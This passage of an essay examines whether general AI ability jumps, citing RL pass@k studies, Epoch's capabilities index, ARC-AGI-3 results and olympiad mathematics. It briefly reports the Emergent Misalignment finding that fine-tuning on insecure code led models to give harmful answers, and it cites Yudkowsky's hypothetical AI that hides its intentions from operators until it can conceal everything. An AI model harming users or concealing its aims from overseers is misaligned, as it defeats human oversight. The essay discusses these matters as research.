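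They tested this by giving each model many tries at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any answer was correct. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one try, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Researchers call the average of this probability over all the problems pass@*k*.

Suppose a test has ten problems, and a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each one on any try. After training, the model solves five of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other five. With one try per problem, the trained model scores 45 per cent on average and the base model scores 2 per cent. With 256 tries, the base model solves about 99 per cent of the problems, while the trained model still solves only 50 per cent. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 35 tries.

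Yue and colleagues found this crossing in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams, in both Qwen and Llama models. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. During one training run, the one-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share that the model could solve in 256 tries fell.

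A model given many tries can reach a correct answer by guessing, so the team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. The results for programming were similar, and a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The team also checked whether the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. It did, but they examined only two problems.

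Training on a stronger model's worked solutions gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model, however many tries each was given. The additional ability came from the larger model.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test and found that the result depends on the task and the model. On the AIME, their smaller base model overtook its trained version at 64 tries, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the larger base model never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models could not solve within the number of tries tested. The Qwen models' original training probably included few such puzzles, so there may have been less for the new training to bring out. Sampling a trained model's words more randomly also improved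 its results with many tries, so Cheng and colleagues advise caution with pass@*k*.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that training does encourage correct reasoning. This addresses guessing on a larger scale than reading a few dozen solutions by hand. It matters less for programming, where guessing was never a likely explanation for correct answers.

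The number of problems a model can solve may also fall even though training has made some new ones solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised the total above the base model's, while training on problems it usually solved could lower the total. The loss may therefore come from practising too long on easy problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right at different times, because early training concentrates on answers that already work and prolonged training begins to find others.

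Even where training adds something, it may not teach a model to combine skills in new ways. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that learned two mathematical skills separately and became good at each, but in almost every case failed at problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend chains of two steps to chains of three to five if the earlier training had included some two-step chains. Without them, the model didn't improve, although it could do every step separately. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had, so this question is still open.

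Yue and colleagues seem to be right about much of the gain in mathematics, where other evidence also suggests that the base models had more ability than their answers showed. They are probably wrong that training never adds anything. The training also matters more in practice than their result might suggest, because a base model that finds the right answer once in 256 tries is useful only if somebody can recognise that answer. A program can do that for a mathematics problem, but a hospital manager with 256 proposed staff rotas would have to read them all.

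If the ability was there all along, it is an overhang in the sense of the two-route model. Training on text had built it up, and a much shorter course of training on mathematics made it usable. What people can do with a system could then jump, even though the underlying ability had grown slowly. But the general ability would have come from predicting varied text, not from the narrow training on mathematics.

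### All these models learned from broad text first

Every language model in these experiments was trained on a large and varied collection of text before it was trained on puzzles, mathematics or code, so none of the experiments shows general ability arising from a narrow task alone. The Logic-RL model could interpret a geometry question because it had already learned English and some mathematics, neither of which it would have learned from 5,000 puzzles about knights and knaves.

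*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examines this dependence in an artificial setting where researchers control each stage of training. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to unusual contexts only if the model's initial training had included at least a little of those contexts. This supports the explanation Cheng and colleagues gave for their results in six fields.

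AlphaZero is closer to a pure test of narrow training, and its skill at one game did not carry over to another. Nobody has shown that a network trained from the start only on mathematics would generalize better, and it presumably could not read everyday text such as a letter.

The experiments also used fairly small models. Xie, Huan, Chu and Cheng and their respective colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and companies train much larger ones. Cheng and colleagues found signs that larger models gain more new ability from this training, so the results may understate the effect in the largest systems.

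### Narrow training can change conduct broadly

The widest effect of narrow training that researchers have measured is on how models behave. Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They fine-tuned several models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful responses to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

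Fine-tuning on code was probably not enough to cause the change, because models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Perhaps the training that caused the change made a model more like an assistant willing to harm the person asking for help, and this affected its other answers too.

This is a clear case of work on a narrow task changing a broad quality that was not the target, but the change is in conduct, not ability. Any model trained on enough internet text can already write something toxic, so becoming more likely to do so requires no new skill. Ren and colleagues found that training on worked solutions had a related side-effect. It improved reasoning in other fields but made the models less safe, which a developer who checked only the reasoning scores would have missed.

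The table sets out the main results and the conditions under which they held:

| Training | What transferred | What did not | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Xie and colleagues) | Larger puzzles and competition mathematics | No tests outside logic and mathematics | A Qwen model, in a family where mathematics improves after many kinds of training |
| Mathematics, by reinforcement learning (Huan and colleagues) | Science, programming and planning | Medicine and following instructions barely changed | Much of the planning gain probably did not depend on mathematics |
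| Mathematics, from worked solutions (Huan and colleagues) | Science and planning | Programming and ordinary language tasks got worse | Ren and colleagues found better transfer with longer training and good solutions |
| The same mathematics problems in two model families (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) | Some other tasks improved | Others got worse | Qwen and Gemma often moved in opposite directions |
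| One of six fields at a time (Cheng and colleagues) | Easier mathematics, programming and science | Logic, simulation, tables and the hardest tests | Fields that were probably common in the original text gained most |
| One version of a card game or street task (Chu and colleagues) | New rules and new pictures for the same task | No tests in other fields | Reinforcement learning after some initial fine-tuning |
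| Conversation, scored by a reward model (*Where and What to Reward?*) | Mathematics and programming | In the other direction, program-checked training reached a plateau on open-ended tasks | Small models giving single answers |
| Code with security flaws (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*) | Harmful conduct on general questions | No such change after secure code or flawed code presented as educational | A change in conduct, with no gain in ability |

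## Whether general ability has arrived in jumps

Training on mathematics improved some of a model's other abilities, barely changed others and made a few worse. If abilities can change this independently, there may be no single general ability that could jump, in which case premise 4 would be about something that doesn't exist. So before looking for jumps, we need to know whether language models have a measurable general ability.

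### One ability or many

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that one underlying quality, general intelligence, affects all the scores. In later collections of test results, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people.

The figure for language models is similar. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, searched for a common factor in benchmark results. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. That sum accounted for about half of the difference. Its weights were all positive, so models that did better at graduate-level science also tended to do better at programming and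 competition mathematics. Only one other component stood out from random noise, and only barely.

Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for pairs from different fields.

Other researchers have disagreed about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* reports that in 2023 Ilić found one general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It suggests that such results may conflict partly because the sets of tests cover too few kinds of ability.

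A common factor can also reflect something other than a common ability. Suppose a primary school tests its pupils on spelling, sums and the long jump. The oldest children will mostly lead in all three, so one factor will account for much of the variation, but it will largely measure age. Release date has a similar effect on language models' scores. Epoch warns that the correlations are higher when a benchmark's results span many years, because models released far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

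Developers might also create the common factor themselves. Epoch's essay on Claudiness describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay for all of them at once because customers want models that do many things.

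The weak second component slightly favours the contingent world. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. They were good at carrying out jobs on a computer and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side-effect. A more recent comparison shows similar unevenness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale but scored 164 on the software scale, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

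In the contingent world, premise 3 is mostly false, and a broad measure of ability would rise about as steadily as developers' spending on it. In the deep world, general ability could jump, and a jump should appear on many benchmarks at once. Epoch thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, since some ability surely carries over between tasks. Either way, an average over many benchmarks is a reasonable place to look for a jump, though developers may have trained for many of them.

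### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. A model gets a higher score for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch can therefore compare two models even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmark.

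In a statistical model of this kind, an AI model with ability *θ* has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))) on a benchmark with difficulty *b*. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The number *a* sets how steeply the expected score rises around that point.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150, and the best model's ability rises evenly from 142.5 to 157.5 over a year. If the steepness, *a*, is 0.1, the expected score rises from 32 to 68 per cent. If *a* is 0.4, it rises from 5 to 95 per cent. Steady progress in ability can therefore raise a benchmark score from near zero to nearly perfect within a year, which is a good reason not to infer a jump in general ability from a single benchmark.

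Epoch set the scale's units by convention, assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

### The size of the largest steps

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and with more reinforcement learning at the leading companies.

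The table gives the size of some record-setting steps in years of progress at the earlier rate, using the scores that Epoch AI gives in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| Model | Release | Score | Rise over the previous record | Years of progress at 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
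| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

GPT-4 was the biggest single step in the table, but it came a year after the previous record, so it was about on trend. The most abrupt rise came with the reasoning models, when the record rose by 10 points between May and December 2024, or about one and a quarter years of earlier progress in seven months. The rise is 12.3 points, or about a year and a half of earlier progress, if measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June.

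Epoch's margins of error don't change the picture much. Within them, the rise from Gemini 1.5 Pro to o1 equals between 0.7 and 2.3 years of progress at the earlier rate. A jump of ten years' progress at that rate would have been 80 points. Lee puts Astra at 166, which is about 40 points above GPT-4.

Progress has since continued at the faster rate of about 15 points a year, with the record rising 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra. Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and 4 ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the current rate, those leads equal about seven weeks and three months of progress, respectively. Epoch has since changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from different editions may not match exactly.

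The two-route model predicts roughly this pattern, a faster trend with only a small step, when a field switches promptly to a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher, which the report calls a one-off jump, and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the evidence for a jump depends partly on the choice of curve.

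The three measures were the index itself, an index of mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained for conditions like these, but WeirdML had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

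If that explanation is right, the record goes against premise 4. The sudden gains came in mathematics and code, which developers were working on directly, while scores on a less familiar test kept improving at the same pace as before. If the side-effect argument were correct, the ability that developers weren't targeting should have been the one to jump.

### What the index could miss

The number of years in a jump depends on a scale that researchers chose. If they stretched the top of the scale so that each point there counted double, the same models would show much larger steps at the end. The data don't rule out this scale, because general ability, unlike the speed of a ship, has no natural unit. But only an extreme stretch would turn a step of about one year into one of ten.

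A small jump in years can also matter more in AI than elsewhere. A merchant in 1850 could ignore a ship that was a year ahead of others, but a language model a year ahead of its rivals would beat them at nearly everything, because the field gains 15 points a year on the index. The index shows no sign of such a lead for any release since GPT-4, which no model in Epoch's table overtook for almost a year.

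Benchmarks also leave out much of what people mean by general ability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. He says figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, general ability at work has risen more slowly than the index, which makes a hidden jump less likely. An ability that no benchmark covers could still have jumped without moving the index.

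### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a smaller version of premise 4 since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, and the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights.

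All these versions had learned to predict the next word, and the larger ones did so more accurately, with no sudden change. So an ability that training did not target seemed to jump while next-word prediction improved steadily, as we would expect from premises 2 and 4.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of these leaps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. An exact-match rule gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they measured how far GPT-3's answers were from the right ones, symbol by symbol, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

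The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an answer needs ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and one mistake spoils the answer:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Going from 50 to 70 per cent on each step is a large improvement, but it adds less than 3 points to the final score, while going from 90 to 95 per cent adds 25. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the model had suddenly learned the task near the end, although anyone measuring single steps could have predicted the rise.

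The reply removes much of the mystery, but some of the practical problem remains. A tax return with nine correct steps and one wrong one still gives the wrong tax, so the taxpayer cares about the right-hand column. Usefulness can therefore rise steeply even when accuracy improves evenly. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Reasoning models can sometimes go back and correct a step, so the real curve is different.

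The dispute matters to premise 4 mainly because it shows what would count as evidence. Scores can rise sharply while ability improves steadily if a test marks answers only as right or wrong, or if its scores rise steeply with ability. To show that general ability jumped, we would need a sharp rise that remains when the scoring is changed and that appears on tests developers have not prepared for.

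### ARC-AGI-3

The essay on Claudiness proposes telling the deep world from the contingent one by finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and seeing whether models with high general scores do well on it. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was an attempt at such a benchmark. It is the third version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, and the first that a player learns by playing.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a set of small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it without having seen it before.

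The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a typical good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and a model takes 20, the model's efficiency is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25 per cent for the level. If the model takes 40 moves, it scores about 6 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a player must finish the earlier ones to reach them.

Scores were very low when the test came out and rose within about half a year. These are results for private games, run with ARC Prize's own simple software:

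| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release, March 2026) | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The years-of-progress measure isn't useful here, because the test had hardly any earlier trend to extend. But the rise came in several steps, from two companies. When GPT-5.6 came out, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, the test would be solved by the end of the year. So anyone following the trend had some warning, but only months of it.

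ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change", which sounds like a jump in general ability. But ARC Prize declined at the time to call Astra AGI, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Several other things could also have made the rise so steep.

#### Scoring and memory

The scoring rule compresses low scores and spreads out high ones. Suppose a model plays as efficiently as a person but has a 50 per cent chance of passing each level. On a game with five levels, it would score about 12 per cent on average, because it would seldom reach the later levels, which count most. With a 90 per cent chance at each level, it would score about 69 per cent, nearly six times as much, although its chance of passing each level would have less than doubled.

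Squaring the efficiency adds to this in principle, but probably not much in practice. The best models mostly either failed to work out a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games slowly before they learned to solve them efficiently.

The software around the model, which developers call a harness, made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some short notes. In long games, it could no longer see the earliest moves either. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it.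 The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

Astra gained in the same way. With the equivalent settings its best score was 99.9 per cent. Even with its reasoning effort set to none it scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than the 62.7 it scored with maximum reasoning on the simple harness. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between Sol's 7.8 and Astra's 62.7. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 per cent can't be compared with Sol's score.

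If two settings could triple a score, models already had some of the ability before the official results showed it. This small overhang explains part of the apparent jump, but not all of it, because the scores from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent came from the simple harness. With OpenAI's settings, too, Sol had reached only 38 per cent on the public games, while Astra scored above 96 per cent on the harder private ones.

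#### When a test becomes a target

ARC Prize's earlier tests show how quickly an unfamiliar task can become familiar. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. Then a competition offering $600,000 to anyone who passed 85 per cent attracted more than 1,430 teams, and progress sped up. Reasoning models appeared in the same year, so the prize can't explain all of the faster progress. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, the latest models did poorly on the first version if they answered without reasoning first.

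Keeping a test's puzzles private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but its developer can still train it on similar puzzles. A model can invent and solve these puzzles, a program can check the solutions, and the developer can train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of them, few of the real puzzles would be new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a response from Google's Gemini 3 to a prompt that contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

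ARC-AGI-3 has less public material to practise on, and its private games differ more from the public ones. ARC Prize also keeps specially prepared systems off its main ranking as far as it can, because their gains may not carry over to other games. In one early trial, researchers built a harness around a few public games. Their strategy raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but the model still scored 0 on another.

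No outsider knows how much the companies trained for the test. Unlike its predecessors, Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and Anthropic has not explained the model's gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by far less than on ARC-AGI-3 and scored about the same as two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type.

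Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. A single bad game could be an accident, and Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. Both accounts may be partly true. Ning expects models to learn to handle a wider range of cases as researchers add harder and stranger ones, as he says happened with coding tests. On that view, developers build general ability gradually, by making more kinds of problems familiar to models, even if models master each test quickly.

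The best check for Astra is to compare it with Sol on broader measures. Astra's score was eight times Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, but only 4 points higher on Epoch's index. Another organisation, Artificial Analysis, also combines many tests into its Intelligence Index. TNW reports that Astra first scored 61 on that index, the same as Sol, with gains in some areas and losses in others. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks. If general ability had jumped in the deep sense, we would expect more of these scores to have risen.

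This comparison has a weakness, because the composite indexes mostly test knowledge, mathematics and programming. A real jump in the ability to learn an unfamiliar game might barely raise their scores. AI systems had been weak at learning from experience. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems struggled to improve by playing it. Results for Astra on several new tests of this kind would be much more informative than another composite score.

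The most plausible reading is that Astra and Opus 5 got better at working out unfamiliar situations, but that the scoring and some practice on similar games made the improvement look larger than it was. Even if the whole rise were general ability, it would be a poor example of general intelligence arriving as a side-effect of narrow work, because ARC Prize built the test to measure general ability and published it as a challenge, and OpenAI announced its result as a landmark. A jump under those conditions would support Yudkowsky's view that a quality can leap while people are pursuing it, as the strength of Go programs did with AlphaGo.

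## When it pays to aim at general ability

ARC Prize and OpenAI were openly pursuing general ability, whereas under premise 1 researchers pursue only narrow tasks. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that researchers will work hard on general intelligence if it would help a lot with tasks they care about. If it wouldn't help much, a jump in general intelligence would change little, unless its usefulness rises suddenly for some separate reason.

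### If general ability is useful

Christiano expects the designers of early AI systems to make them as useful as possible. If general ability is very valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. The first general systems would then be weak, and people would improve them.

A weak general system is worth buying when someone can check its work quickly. Suppose a clerk at a letting agency takes ten minutes to answer a tenant's letter. If an AI system drafts the replies, she spends two minutes reading each one and can send a share *u* of them unchanged. She writes the rest herself, so a letter takes her 2 + 10(1 − *u*) minutes on average. The system saves her time once *u* passes 20 per cent. If nobody could check the drafts, the agency would need nearly all of them to be right.

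Christiano also argues from profit. If a developer can raise a certain sum for an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much for one that would merely transform it, and would have made enormous profits in those six months. Starting from $10 billion and halving the sum ten times gives a system that cost about $10 million five years earlier. On this reasoning, investors fund weaker systems for years before the powerful one exists.

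Each step works only if half the money still buys something worth having. In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion only if there are no sharp jumps in the technology, in what it can do, or in the world where people use it. He adds that a slightly worse system may well exist but not produce the exciting result that persuades a board to spend $100 million on a bigger one. In the case of GPT-2, the worse system was enough, since OpenAI went on to train the larger GPT-3.

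### If its usefulness is small or has a threshold

General ability might bring so little benefit that nobody works toward it. In 2018, Christiano thought this was already true of one kind. He believed people could have built systems that would learn on their own and eventually reach any level of ability, but extremely slowly, and that this kind of generality wasn't important to performance. He did not give the full argument and said his case didn't depend on it. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't see where the argument was heading. If Christiano was right, though, somebody could have built such a system overnight and almost nobody else would have noticed.

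The exception is an ability that is worth little below some level and a great deal above it. Yudkowsky's examples include AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The second version, unlike the first, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. He also imagines an AI system that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious because they would catch it, but a system that could hide everything would go ahead. Self-improvement could have a threshold too. If each improvement leads on average to 0.999 further ones, the process dies out, but at 1.001 it can grow without limit.

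Laws and slow institutions can also make an ability nearly worthless for a time. Yudkowsky points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little, because approval takes most of the time. He therefore doubted that AI would affect the economy much before it was powerful enough to get around such obstacles. In March 2026, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* described language models as already good enough for plenty of extremely valuable office work. Weak general ability has therefore been worth paying for, as Christiano's reply requires, although there could still be a threshold at a higher level of ability.

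A threshold alone doesn't restore the side-effect argument. People who know about a threshold will pay for progress towards it, like the gun manufacturers who knew what a 500-metre bullet would be worth. General ability could then improve steadily and still have sudden consequences. For it to jump because nobody was working on it, people would have to be unaware of the threshold, or think it was too far away to be worth funding.

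### The price of doing everything

Whether developers aim at general ability also depends on how much it costs compared with building narrow systems. *Does generality pay*, written when GPT-3 was new, argues that if one general system can do the jobs of a collection of narrow systems equally well, society will probably adopt whichever option is cheaper to build and use.

Suppose, for illustration, that a general system costs £1 billion to build and a specialised one costs £5 million per task. If running them costs nothing, the general system is cheaper once there are more than 200 tasks. Now suppose each use costs three pence on the general system and one penny on a specialised one. A firm that already has access to the general system will gain from building a specialised one only if it expects to use it more than 250 million times. Sorting a whole country's post might require that many uses,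 but most tasks wouldn't. A task worth less than £5 million in total wouldn't justify building a specialised system at all, though the general system could do it for three pence a time.

So the case for generality depends largely on there being many small tasks, and the case for specialisation on there being a few very large ones. Both kinds of system can make money at once, whereas the two-route model assumed that the field had 20 known tasks and had to choose one route.

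Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whose podcast interview prompted the essay, had given reasons to expect specialisation. It was easier to build separate systems that each played one Atari game well than one system that played them all. Cells become more specialised in larger organisms, and so do workers in more complex economies. He then listed some considerations in favour of generality in a comment under *Does generality pay*.

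Developers have reason to aim at general ability when data for the narrow task is scarce. If there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet writer would probably be to train a model only on them. Because there are so few, developers do better to train it on English in general and then on the sonnets. Another commenter gives a real example: translation into languages with little training text improved when the system also learned from other languages. Garfinkel notes that this is a reason to train general systems, but that the systems people end up using could still be narrow.

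He also mentions uncertainty about future tasks and the effort of coordination. Three people cooking a meal have to agree who does what, which a cook working alone doesn't need to do. *Does generality pay* itself adds convenience to these reasons, since a person can ask GPT-3 in plain English for a translation but has to learn a different set of commands for each specialised program.

Generality also has drawbacks. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* argues that a general system takes longer to train and needs more checking, because people can ask it to do so many things. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* questions whether building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is one of the best ways to reach a goal in a single field. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think AI should embrace specialisation. But the ideal in their title is an *adaptable*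 intelligence, and being able to learn new specialities is much of what general ability means here.

### Olympiad mathematics

Mathematics should favour specialised systems, because a program can check proofs and supply endless practice. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a fairly direct comparison between specialised and general systems. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each.

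In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems had together solved four of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, scoring 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and learned by the method behind AlphaZero. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People had to translate the problems into formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days.

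A year later, OpenAI announced that an experimental general reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 contest. It read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit, without using other software. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than a narrow method made for the task. Google DeepMind, which had used specialised systems the year before, reached the same score with a version of Gemini, its general language model.

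| System | Kind | Contest | Points out of 42 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 2024 | 28 | Up to three days |
| OpenAI's experimental model | General | 2025 | 35 | Within contest limits |
| Gemini with Deep Think | General | 2025 | 35 | Within contest limits |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Specialised | 2025 | 30 | Three days |

The problems differ between years, so only the 2025 rows are directly comparable. The general models did better in those rows, though by less than the table suggests. Seed-Prover, which also works in Lean, solved a fifth problem after the deadline, and the company Harmonic reported five solutions from another formal system. DeepMind had given Gemini a selection of good mathematical solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while the contest's own graders marked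 DeepMind's. These general models were not yet products, and MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, found that the best publicly available model scored 13 points, below the level for a bronze medal.

A specialised prover also keeps an advantage that the points don't reflect, because a computer can check its Lean proofs, whereas an expert has to read a proof in English and may miss a mistake. An engineer verifying pacemaker software might reasonably prefer the specialised prover, even though it is slower.

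OpenAI saw a similar pattern in programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the company's general models with o1-ioi, a version that used hand-made strategies for the 2024 informatics olympiad. Under contest rules, o1-ioi finished around the middle of the field. The later general model o3 reached gold-medal level on the same problems without those strategies. This shows that a specialised system's advantage may last only until the next general model appears, though it doesn't show that o3 did better because it was general, since o3 was also a newer and stronger model.

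### Training specialists to build a generalist

In 2026 several developers started training specialist models as a step towards a general one. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, they make several copies of a model that has learned from varied text and train each copy by reinforcement learning in a single field, such as mathematics or programming. They then train one general model with the specialists as its teachers.

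The student writes its own answer to a problem. At each word, its teacher, the specialist in that field, assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The penalty at each word is the sum, over the possible words, of *s* × log₂(*s*/*t*), where *s* is the student's probability and *t* the teacher's. For example, if the only possible words are "multiply" and "add", the student might give each 50 per cent, while the mathematics teacher gives them 90 and 10. The penalty is then about 0.74 bits, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher.

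Xiaomi introduced this method in January 2026 with about six teachers, and DeepSeek and Nvidia have since used more than ten. Other developers use different methods. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 on coding, vision and reasoning together.

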